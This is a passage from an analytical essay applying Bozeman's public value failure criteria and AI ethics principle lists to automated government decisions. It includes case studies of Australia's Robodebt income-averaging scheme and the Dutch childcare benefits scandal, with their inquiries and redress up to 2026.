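The four boxes also don't show differences of degree. Schiff and colleagues point out that public value failures can be partial and may interact. A benefits office that wrongly refuses one claim in a thousand and one that wrongly refuses half could both fall under public failure, though few people would think them equally bad.

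### Public value mapping

The criteria belong to a larger method, public value mapping, for judging whether publicly funded research can achieve the social goals that justify it. CSPO's *Public Value Mapping* describes a project led by Sarewitz and Bozeman that rests on three assumptions: analysts can identify public values, including those economics captures poorly; they can assess public values failure much as economists assess market failure; and they can judge an innovation by the public values it achieves as well as by its contribution to growth. Each of the project's planned case studies would start with an explicit statement of the public values under examination.

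Bozeman's slides divide the method into twelve steps. The analyst chooses a field of research and the social outcomes it should affect, identifies measurable public values, and works out which of them are means to others. Some of the measures come from mission statements and statutory guidelines. After surveying the researchers, their institutions and the problems they are working on, the analyst draws a causal model from the research to the social outcomes. In the later steps, the analyst tests this model against evidence, looks for alternatives where it fails, and writes a summary and recommendations.

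An early study of US cancer research shows why the causal model matters. In Bozeman's reconstruction, funding from 1948 to 1971 rested on the theory that basic science would lead to unspecified good results. The War on Cancer then made lower cancer rates the goal and added comprehensive cancer centres. Later programmes added research on behaviour and whole populations, and translational research, which turns laboratory findings into treatments. Bozeman still found gaps, including access to health care. A new drug does little for patients who cannot see a doctor, so cancer research can succeed in the laboratory while public health hardly improves. Without a causal model, an analyst might blame the scientists for the lack of improvement.

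According to the slides, analysts usually had to invent the theory behind a programme because nobody had written one down, although they had less trouble finding social indicators than they had expected. Bozeman called the method "not yet a stable methodological construct" and advised analysts to choose fields with clear, unified goals. That advice is hard to follow with a system such as the benefits agency's fraud model, whose goals conflict.

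### Two problems of fit with AI

Bozeman's definition of public values failure concerns things people lack, which the slides call the "goods and services required to achieve public values". Many complaints about AI are instead about something an organisation has done to people. If the police arrest a man because software matched his face to a stranger's, his problem is not a shortage of goods or services in any ordinary sense.

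Schiff and colleagues define public value failure more loosely, as the failure to realise public values. This definition easily covers the arrest. But it drops the requirement that both the market and the public sector fall short, so an error that a court corrected the next morning could count as a failure just as much as one that was never corrected.

It seems better to keep Bozeman's requirement and look for a missing protection. The arrested man needed an officer to check the match against other evidence, and the 4,000 households in the benefits example needed a hearing before their payments stopped. Neither the software's supplier nor the state provided these protections. The protection must be a specific one that the society already recognises, for instance in its law. Without that limit, an analyst could describe any harm as the absence of whatever would have prevented it, so every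 harm would meet the definition.

The public sector also includes courts, auditors and ombudsmen, so one agency's misconduct does not prove that the whole sector failed. If a court restores the households' payments within a week, the public sector has arguably worked. But if the court takes five years, the families go without support in the meantime, and the eventual judgment does not undo that failure.

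The subsistence criterion has a narrower problem. The 2002 version referred to market transactions, and stopping a family's housing support is not a market transaction. Read literally, the criterion would miss one of the most direct ways an automated decision system can take away someone's means of living. The later version covers threats to subsistence from any source, so it is the sensible one to use for government systems. But success with the later version would be evidence for the amended criterion, and only partly for the 2002 list.

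### A five-step procedure

Bozeman's criteria leave a lot to the judgement of the person applying them. Two analysts could reach opposite verdicts on the same case because they had different values in mind, or because one accepted a newspaper's allegation and the other waited for a court's finding. A fixed procedure makes such differences visible:

1. **Name the value and its source.** The source might be a constitution, a statute or a survey of citizens. "Fairness" is too broad, but "eligible people receive their housing support" is specific enough to check.
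2. **State the criterion's condition.** Where versions differ, as they do for subsistence, say which one applies.
3. **Cite evidence that the condition held.** It should identify who went without what, and when, and show that neither the market nor another public body filled the gap.
4. **Consider rival explanations.** The harm may come from an isolated technical fault, an ordinary market failure or a trade-off that voters knowingly accepted.
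5. **Give a verdict with a confidence level.** Confidence is high if official or independent records establish the condition and the rival explanations fit badly. It is moderate if the condition is well supported but a serious rival remains, and low if the value itself or a central fact is in dispute.

Landsat is a useful test case because it is not obvious whether it meets the criteria. The value would be public access to environmental information that taxpayers had paid to collect. The basis for treating this as a public value is weak, since Congress had voted to commercialise the programme. Benefit hoarding requires that someone took control of the images and limited their distribution. EOSAT controlled the sales and charged several thousand dollars per image, which put large studies beyond many researchers' budgets.

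The strongest rival explanation is market failure. A satellite is expensive, but another copy of an image costs almost nothing, so any price high enough to pay for the satellite will exclude some people who could have used the image. The grid allows both diagnoses to be true. But market failure explains the exclusion without appealing to public values, and Resources for the Future reports substantial controversy over who should pay for such data. Benefit hoarding is a plausible diagnosis here, but confidence in it is low and it adds little to the market failure explanation.

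## Ethics principle lists and what counts as a better diagnosis

The usual alternative to Bozeman's criteria is a principle list, which names general values for AI such as fairness, transparency and accountability. An official asked to review the benefits agency's fraud model would probably use one of these lists before Bozeman's 2002 article on public administration. His criteria are worth the extra effort only if they give a better diagnosis, and "better" needs a definition that does not favour either method.

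### What the lists contain

Principle lists multiplied quickly after 2016. *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) traces some of the early ones. Several thousand people signed the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, and the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, issued seven principles the same year. Google and a committee of the UK House of Lords published their own in 2018.

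Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents on AI ethics principles and grouped their contents under eleven principles. Private companies issued 19 of the documents, and government agencies issued 18.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
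| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents, though each of the five most common appeared in more than half. Solidarity appeared least often, and the few documents that mentioned it mostly related it to jobs and the social safety net. A typical list from this period would have given a welfare official plenty of guidance on explaining a model but little on whether claimants could still pay the rent, although some documents included a right to appeal or redress under fairness.

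Later counts gave similar results. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld et al., 2020) grouped the contents of 36 prominent documents under eight themes and found fairness and non-discrimination in all 36 documents, though broad themes make a unanimous result more likely. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) reviewed 200 documents. These came from 37 countries, according to *Researchers Measure Global Consensus Over the Ethical Use of AI* in Architecture & Governance Magazine. The most common principles were transparency (82.5%), security (78%), justice (75.5%), privacy (68.5%) and accountability (67%), much the same top five as in 2019.

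The lists are similar partly because they draw on medical ethics, which has four classic principles: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Whittlestone and colleagues cite a proposal that many AI lists reduce to these four plus explicability, which covers whether people can understand a system and hold someone accountable for it. They could not tell whether the overlap reflected deep agreement or only groups reading the same papers. The lists also came from a narrow range of issuers. Jobin and colleagues found that those in the United States and the United Kingdom accounted for more than a third of the documents, and that no African or South American country had produced its own. Like Bozeman's inventory of scholarly publications, these counts therefore show only what the people who write such documents think worth mentioning.

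The two main international lists are newer or have since changed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019. OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* describes five values-based principles and five recommendations for policymakers. The principles cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. A revision in May 2024 addressed privacy, intellectual property, safety and the integrity of information more directly, and OECD (2024) counted 47 adherents, including the European Union. Inclusive growth is a condition of society, like Nelson and Bozeman's nine public values, so the two kinds of list differ only in emphasis.

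UNESCO adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, and member states apply it voluntarily. It lists values, principles and areas for policy action separately, and parts of it are quite specific. For example, it rules out using AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, in which a government rates people by their behaviour. An analyst could check whether a government had breached either prohibition.

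### The argument against principle lists

Nelson argues that AI governance needs more than abstract lists. Together with the work of Whittlestone and colleagues and of Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, the essay supports an argument with three premises:

1. People who endorse a list agree on its words and not on what the words require.
2. The list does not settle conflicts between its principles.
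3. Nothing follows from the list about who must act.

If all three are true, a list of ethics principles alone is a poor way to decide whether a deployment has failed, and an even worse way to decide what to do next.

Good evidence suggests that much of the agreement is in wording only. Nelson observes that everyone supports fairness, yet Americans have argued for decades over affirmative action in hiring and college admissions. Mittelstadt calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", meaning that people can reasonably interpret them in conflicting ways, and that the conflict may surface only when someone puts the concept into practice. Jobin and colleagues found differing interpretations even of transparency, the most popular principle. Depending on the document, it could mean disclosing source code, the use of data, a system's limitations or investments in AI. The benefits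 agency could publish its model's 95% accuracy and call itself transparent without telling a suspended claimant why the payments had stopped.

Nelson's other example is less convincing. Prominent researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Nelson takes this as a sign that people can agree on AI ethics only "on the tamest of terms" and asks who could disagree with the statement. But Nelson at least partly disagrees with it, calling the risks "hyperbolic" in the same essay. The statement is also not a list of principles.

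Some items on these lists are specific. Australia's principles, reproduced in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix*, include contestability, a process for challenging outcomes. The benefits agency stopped payments to 4,000 eligible households without hearing from them first, and an assessor applying this principle could notice the problem without a theory of justice.

Conflicts between principles are harder to deal with. Whittlestone and colleagues discuss a House of Lords report which held that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Some systems can diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors but cannot give such an explanation. Applied strictly, the rule would sacrifice patients' health for explicability, and a list that contains both values does not show whether this is right. Jobin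 and colleagues describe another conflict, in which developers may need larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, but collecting them reduces people's control over their own data. Mittelstadt adds that there is no universally accepted ranking of principles to settle such conflicts.

An assessor can condemn many bad deployments without ranking the principles, because these deployments breach several at once and serve none of the others particularly well. The lack of a ranking makes diagnosis harder in close cases, such as a fraud model that wrongly stops payments to a few families but protects a great deal of public money.

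Jobin and colleagues support the remaining premise, about who must act, more than Nelson does. The 84 documents they read variously assigned responsibility to developers, designers, institutions or a whole industry, and 13 did not specify an audience. It was also unclear who should enforce the principles.

Mittelstadt explains why this is a greater problem in AI than in medicine, where general principles have worked reasonably well. Doctors share the aim of helping patients and have a legal duty to put patients' interests first. Their profession has centuries of experience with misconduct, and its ethics committees and similar bodies turn principles into daily practice. A doctor who seriously breaches professional standards can lose their licence. AI developers have little of this. They come from many fields, their employers answer to shareholders, and a software engineer expelled from the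 ACM can keep writing software.

The comparison fits private developers better than it fits government departments, as Mittelstadt partly concedes. A benefits agency has legal duties to its claimants that a court can enforce. A list of principles for public deployments may not need to specify who is responsible, because the law often does so already.

The three premises reasonably support the claim that a list of principles is not enough by itself, but they give much weaker support to Bozeman's criteria. "Equal rights" is about as open to interpretation as "fairness", the criteria have no weights, and a finding of benefit hoarding does not identify the official who should end it.

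### Whether a code changes decisions

Some critics also make the empirical claim that codes of ethics have no effect on what people do. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told roughly half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it rested on the ACM's code of ethics, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

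Everyone then read 11 vignettes and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Most came from real dilemmas that programmers had posted online, about topics such as collecting user data, intellectual property and honesty to customers. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any vignette, for students or professionals. The result was the same when the student analysis included only those who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page.

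The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest effect. In the vignette on user data, 28% of students who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 44% of those who did not. Among professionals, the figures were 31% and 39%. These gaps may well be due to chance, but they are also compatible with the code having some influence. The control group had also heard that the company took ethics seriously, which made any effect of the code harder to detect. The code was also written for computing in general rather than for AI specifically.

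One vignette resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen programmed cars to reduce their emissions only during official tests. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. This difference does not establish that knowing about a concrete failure works better than a general principle, because students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways. If such knowledge does work better, that would be encouraging for a method built around failures.

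Research in other fields is mixed on whether codes of ethics change behaviour. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and others that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) which found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. It found that codes had an effect only when organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

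These experiments all concern prevention. None tested whether a list could help an auditor recognise a harmful system, which it might do even if it did nothing to stop a developer from building one.

### From principles to rules and audits

Defenders of lists can reply that critics expect too much of lists, which were meant to start a process. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) argues that some criticisms judge one kind of AI ethics by the goals of another. Even Whittlestone and colleagues regard lists as a useful starting point for standards and regulation, and companies and governments have taken many of the next steps since 2019.

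Internal audits were among the earliest attempts to put ethics principles into practice. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposed that companies check before launch whether a system risks failing to meet their declared principles. These audits give principles some practical force, because someone has to look for evidence that the system meets them. But the company is judging its own system against standards it wrote itself.

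Governments have introduced assessments of their own. Wa Nkongolo describes regulation as a "value translation layer" that turns public values into enforceable duties. Canada, for example, requires its agencies to assess an algorithm's risks and document how they will reduce them before deploying it. This addresses the complaint that nobody has to act, because the agency is required to. It also produces a dated record that an analyst can later use to establish what officials knew.

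The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It describes trustworthy AI in terms familiar from principle lists, such as safety, privacy and explainability, and organises the work of achieving it into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary, and its content depends on who is in power. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from it.

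The EU AI Act goes furthest. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits. Before using such a system, a public body must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment that identifies the people the system may affect, the harms they could suffer, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. To assess the fraud model honestly, the public body would have had to explain what happens to a household that the model wrongly flags.

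The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as welfare. An assessor who relies on the Act must therefore check which duties applied when the system was deployed.

The international lists now have practical tools too. In February 2026 the OECD published guidance to help companies put its AI Principles into practice. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* explains that the guidance also supports the OECD's guidelines on responsible business conduct. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, from the campaign group OECD Watch, considers the guidance a useful resource but criticises it for failing to identify many human and environmental risks.

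UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) helps governments apply its Recommendation. UNESCO and India released an assessment of India in 2026, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The assessment covers the whole country's preparedness, so it could not show whether one agency's model had failed.

Principles can also lead an organisation to stop. Amsterdam, for instance, tested a welfare-fraud model for bias and abandoned it after a pilot.

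The reply refutes the claim that lists lead nowhere. It also complicates the comparison with public values failure, because a lawyer who applies the AI Act is using a statute, and much of its precision came from legislators rather than the original principles. Comparing Bozeman's criteria with the statute would therefore favor the principles, while comparing them with a bare list would favor the criteria, which are supported by the five-step procedure. An assessor should take a principle through the same steps, since any advantage the criteria show might otherwise come from the procedure.

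Whittlestone and colleagues also narrow the gap between principle lists and public values failure by recommending that assessors look for tensions between values. Their questions include whether a use of AI that benefits one group harms another and whether a near-term benefit creates a long-term risk. They also mention automation that destroys people's livelihoods and so threatens their basic needs. An assessor who considered all this would come close to identifying benefit hoarding, short time horizons and threats to subsistence, even without Bozeman's criteria.

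### Five tests of a diagnosis

A better method should catch real failures. Testing this requires deployments known to have failed from evidence independent of the method, such as a court judgment or an official inquiry. If "failure" meant public values failure, Bozeman's criteria would win by definition. Famous scandals are also a problem, because assessors who already know the outcome will find fault using almost any method. The test would be fairer if assessors saw only documents that existed before the scandal broke.

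The method should also clear sound deployments. Suppose inquiries have found serious faults in ten systems and thorough audits have cleared another ten. One method flags nine of the faulty systems and seven of the sound ones, while another flags seven of the faulty systems and one of the sound ones. The choice between them depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as it did with the fraud model. Families may lose their homes because of a missed failure, while an agency may spend several months on a review because of a false alarm. Sound deployments are harder to find than faulty ones because few people commission an inquiry into a system that nobody has complained about.

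Third, different assessors should reach the same verdict on the same evidence. Otherwise, an agency's result depends on who reviews it. A method can pass this test and still be useless. For example, assessors applying a rule that condemned every system making more than a thousand decisions a day would always agree, but they would learn very little about the systems.

A diagnosis should also locate the cause, which for value misalignment may lie in the learned behaviour, the objective, the organisation, or the surrounding law and market. "The system is unfair" could describe a fault in any of the four. An assessor's answer can be compared with what investigators later concluded, or with the change that ended the harm.

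The last test is whether the diagnosis points to a remedy, meaning a specific change and someone with the power to make it. For example, if a statute lets an agency suspend payments before a hearing, the legislature could amend it, or the agency could choose not to use the power. Knowing the cause does not always reveal a remedy. Bozeman's criteria may do poorly on this test because they leave the remedy open by design. Principle lists may do better once regulators have attached duties to them.

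A method may do well on some of these tests and badly on others, and adding up the results would hide that. Someone choosing which of 500 systems to investigate cares mostly about catching failures and clearing sound systems, while a minister who already knows a system has failed needs to know the cause and the remedy.

### Measuring agreement between assessors

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two assessors give the same verdict, but some of those matches would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. Suppose two assessors independently judge 40 deployments, with these results:

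| | Second assessor: failure | Second assessor: no failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First assessor: failure** | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| **First assessor: no failure** | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| **Total** | 23 | 17 | 40 |

They agree on 18 failures and 12 non-failures, so their raw agreement is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Each assessor found failure in 23 of the 40 cases, or 57.5%. If they had handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both have said "failure" in 0.575 × 0.575 = 33.1% of cases and both "no failure" in 0.425 × 0.425 = 18.1%. Chance alone would therefore give about 51% agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

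κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) ≈ 0.49

Chance alone would produce about 20 matches, and the assessors agreed on about half of the remaining 20 cases. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.49 counts as moderate. This level of agreement might be enough for choosing which systems to examine more closely, but it is a weak basis for penalising an agency, since one verdict in four would depend on the assessor.

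Raw agreement can look high even when annotators agree little more often than chance would predict. When Smart and colleagues annotated 94 alignment papers, they agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defined value, but their average kappa was only 0.22. Since 79% of the papers did not define it, two annotators who each answered "no" that often at random would agree on about 67% of papers, so 75% is not much better. They agreed more reliably on whether a paper treated values as measurable, with raw agreement of 88.8% and a kappa of 0.54.

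Because kappa depends on how common failures are in the sample, a fair comparison would have assessors apply both methods to the same deployments, and to a reasonably large number of them. With 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval around 0.49 runs from roughly 0.21 to 0.76, so a rival method that scored 0.60 might not be more reliable.

Each assessor was the stricter one on five of the ten disputed deployments, so asking one of them to be more lenient would not help. The ten are worth reading individually, because the five-step procedure should show whether the assessors disagreed about the value at stake or about the evidence, and so which step needs tightening.

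## Threats to subsistence: automated welfare enforcement in Australia and the Netherlands

Two of the best-documented scandals in automated government resemble the benefits agency's fraud model. In each, a government used software to look for overpaid benefits and took money from people who were entitled to keep it. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal unfolded over roughly the same years and led the cabinet to resign in January 2021. Courts and official inquiries have condemned both without using Bozeman's criteria, so their findings are an independent, though retrospective, check on a diagnosis of threat to subsistence.

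### How income averaging created debts

In Australia, a person's entitlement to income support depends on what she earns each fortnight, but employers reported pay to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole financial year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, spread the reported total evenly over the fortnights in that period. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the system raised a debt.

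Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and then draws a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the next 13 with no earnings. Under a simplified version of the real rules, her benefit would fall by 60 cents for every dollar she earned above A$150 a fortnight. She declares everything correctly.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
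| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | nil |
| Benefit received | nil | A$550 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | no claim made | A$40 |
| Overpayment according to the system | nil | A$510 |

Her employer reported A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore cuts her entitlement by 0.60 × (1,000 − 150) = A$510 for each fortnight on benefit. Over 13 fortnights this produces a debt of A$6,630, although she actually owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, which would raise the demand to A$7,293, more than the A$7,150 she received in benefits all year.

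Suppose a man earns A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, claims the same benefit for 13 of those fortnights and declares no earnings. He does owe A$6,630. The tax office records the same annual income for both people, A$26,000, so the department could not tell them apart from that figure alone. It needed to know when each had earned the money.

The error also mainly affected the kind of people who claim benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the official inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method assumed steady earnings throughout the year. Steady earnings are unlikely for people who don't work standard full-time hours, and for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year.

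### Who had to prove what

Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the scheme, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, described the older practice in its 2023 overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The department used to review about 20,000 mismatches a year manually, choosing the files most likely to contain large overpayments. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week.

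The new scheme reversed the burden of proof, so recipients had to show that they did not owe the money. Some had to do this for periods five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. The department also left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people towards a website that many of them could not use.

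If a recipient did not respond, the department calculated the debt by averaging their annual earnings. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had good reason to expect most debts to rest on averaging. Former recipients had often moved house and never saw the letter. Others went online and correctly confirmed their annual earnings, without any warning that the system would then average them. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

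### Four years of warnings

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that income averaging might conflict with the statute, which based entitlement on actual fortnightly income. A February 2015 document for ministers mentioned that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change.

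In the summer of 2016–17, newspapers reported clearly mistaken debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister about the errors that averaging caused. The Commission believes the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at that point. Ministers instead defended it as a way to recover taxpayers' money. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether the scheme was legal but reported in April 2017 that the debts it raised were accurate. Departments then cited that report against their critics.

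Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, repeatedly set aside debts based only on averaged income. The department corrected those cases but kept raising debts the same way, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. A law firm also concluded in draft advice in August 2018 that the practice was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, only after two women had taken their cases to the Federal Court. That month, the court declared that such averages could not establish a debt.

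The government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement. On average, it asserted roughly A$4,070 per person and recovered A$1,970 from each person it took money from. Unlike the woman in the example, one category of claimants owed at least as much as the government had taken, as a proper recalculation showed, though the government had still used an unlawful method to claim it.

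### Settlements and inquiries up to 2026

In 2020 the government agreed to refund or cancel the averaged debts. A court approved a further A$112 million in compensation in 2021. The Royal Commission then made thousands of new documents public, and two members of the class action used them to challenge that settlement as too low. They wanted to argue misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew their conduct was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

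The challenge ended in a larger settlement, which Justice Beach approved on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, including a A$475 million compensation fund. People from whom it recovered money under an unlawful debt can generally take a fixed A$1,750 without further proof. Those with greater losses can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers close relatives and partners who became ill after a death that a Robodebt had materially contributed to.

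About 125,000 people have registered for the settlement, and Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The 2015 budget package that included the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Services Australia expects fixed payments to continue until March 2027 and individual payments to begin only in mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme stopped averaging income (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

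Individual accountability has been limited. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which published its findings on 11 March 2026 (NACC, 2026). NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that two of the six engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either official to prosecutors, because their key admissions to its investigators are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak. The six also included Scott Morrison, who took the plan to Cabinet as minister and later became prime minister (Monash Lens, *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*). The NACC made no finding of corruption against him.

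### Robodebt as a threat to subsistence

The public value at stake is that people with little or no income in a given fortnight receive support in that fortnight. This value comes from the Social Security Act 1991, which ties entitlement to actual fortnightly income for this reason. It also looks durable, since Whiteford found income averaging completely inconsistent with the social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s. Only the later version of the threats to subsistence criterion applies here, because it is not limited to market transactions.

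There is direct evidence that the condition held. The department deducted money from the payments of people still on income support, who often lived on those payments. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the Commission found that others borrowed, ran up credit card debts or drew down their retirement savings to repay. The New Daily reports that some went without food. Beach writes that many deaths connected to the debts have been documented.

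Not all 433,000 people faced this danger. Some had found steady work by the time the letter came, and about 52,000 never had any money taken. The average amount recovered, A$1,970, is also a poor guide to hardship, because it is an annoyance to a full-time employee but more than three fortnights' income to someone on A$550 a fortnight. It is therefore safest to say that the scheme threatened the subsistence of many recipients, without estimating how many.

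Neither the market nor another public body protected people's subsistence in time. The market mainly offered credit to people who had lost part of their benefits, which left them with another debt. The tribunal might cancel the debt of a person who appealed, but its ruling did not help the thousands who never did. The Ombudsman's report made the scheme easier to defend.

Several rival explanations deserve a hearing:

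- **A technical fault.** The online system had plenty of faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it could count the same earnings twice if it failed to match an employer's name. But the woman in the example would owe A$6,630 even if the software worked perfectly.
- **A trade-off that voters accepted.** The governing coalition had promised to reduce public debt, and many voters surely wanted overpaid benefits back. They could hardly have accepted averaging knowingly when the proposal concealed it even from Cabinet.
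- **Plain lawbreaking.** On this view, the government broke a statute and nobody needs Bozeman to see it. But Parliament could have made averaging lawful, in principle even for past years. The woman would then have lost the same money by legal means.

The last rival explanation accounts for a lot, and the law offered the quickest way to stop the scheme. But it doesn't explain why Robodebt was so much worse than, say, an unlawful parking charge. Confidence in the diagnosis is high because official findings establish the threat to subsistence and the rival explanations fit only parts of the case.

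### The Dutch model and the all-or-nothing rule

In the Netherlands, the tax authority's benefits office pays parents much of the cost of childcare in advance and settles the exact amount later. Parents pay the rest and must be able to prove it. From 2013, the office used a risk classification model that learned from past applications known to be correct or incorrect and gave new ones a risk score. Officials checked the applications with high scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no information about why a score was high, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it.

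One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and it later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Foreign nationals qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully, so the office had some reason to check their residence status, but it could have done so without treating foreign nationality as a sign of risk.

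The model can't account for the whole scandal, because officials also chose targets in other ways. In some cases they suspected a childminding agency and stopped payments to all the parents who used it. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of more than 200 families in one such investigation. The office had stopped their benefits before establishing that they were doing anything wrong.

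A check could be ruinous because, under the all-or-nothing rule, a parent who couldn't prove payment of their full contribution to childcare costs lost the entire benefit. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €10,000 and the family must pay the other €2,000, but it can prove payment of only €1,500. A proportionate rule would reduce the benefit in line with the costs the family can account for, €11,500 of the €12,000, so the family would keep about €9,583 and repay €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it would have to repay €10,000, about 24 times as much. If the office found the same gap in three years' records, it could demand €30,000.

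Parents who appealed had little success for years, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, held that the law required this result. The court changed its position in October 2019 and allowed the office to adjust the amount in proportion to what parents had paid. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised legislators and judges as well as officials. The cabinet resigned a month later.

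### The cost of Dutch redress

The redress programme aims to acknowledge the injustice, compensate parents and help their families recover, according to *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Officiële bekendmakingen, 2026). About 69,500 parents had applied by the end of 2023, according to an earlier progress report in Officiële bekendmakingen, but not all of them turned out to be victims.

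Every recognised victim receives at least €30,000. The government told the Dutch senate that, after a full assessment, about 60% received exactly that sum and 40% received more, with an overall average of about €40,400 (Eerste Kamer, 2026). These figures imply that those who received more got roughly €56,000 on average. The total under this part of the programme had passed €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. Public bodies had also cancelled around €1 billion of the families' debts, according to members of parliament (Officiële bekendmakingen).

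The whole programme will cost far more, with a budget approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Thousands of objections are still open, and the target of finishing by the end of 2027 is in doubt. Parents who suffered further losses can submit them through a government website or tell their story to SGH, a foundation that uses their account to estimate the damage. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five choose SGH, which was completing about 300 cases a month in September 2026 when it needed to complete at least 675.

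The Dutch state's liability may also grow. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected mother (Blik op nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). The judges found that the state could have foreseen that years of recovering childcare benefit would harm the children (van Arendonk 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*). The judgment is interim and concerns one family, but members of parliament were asking the government about it eight days later (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

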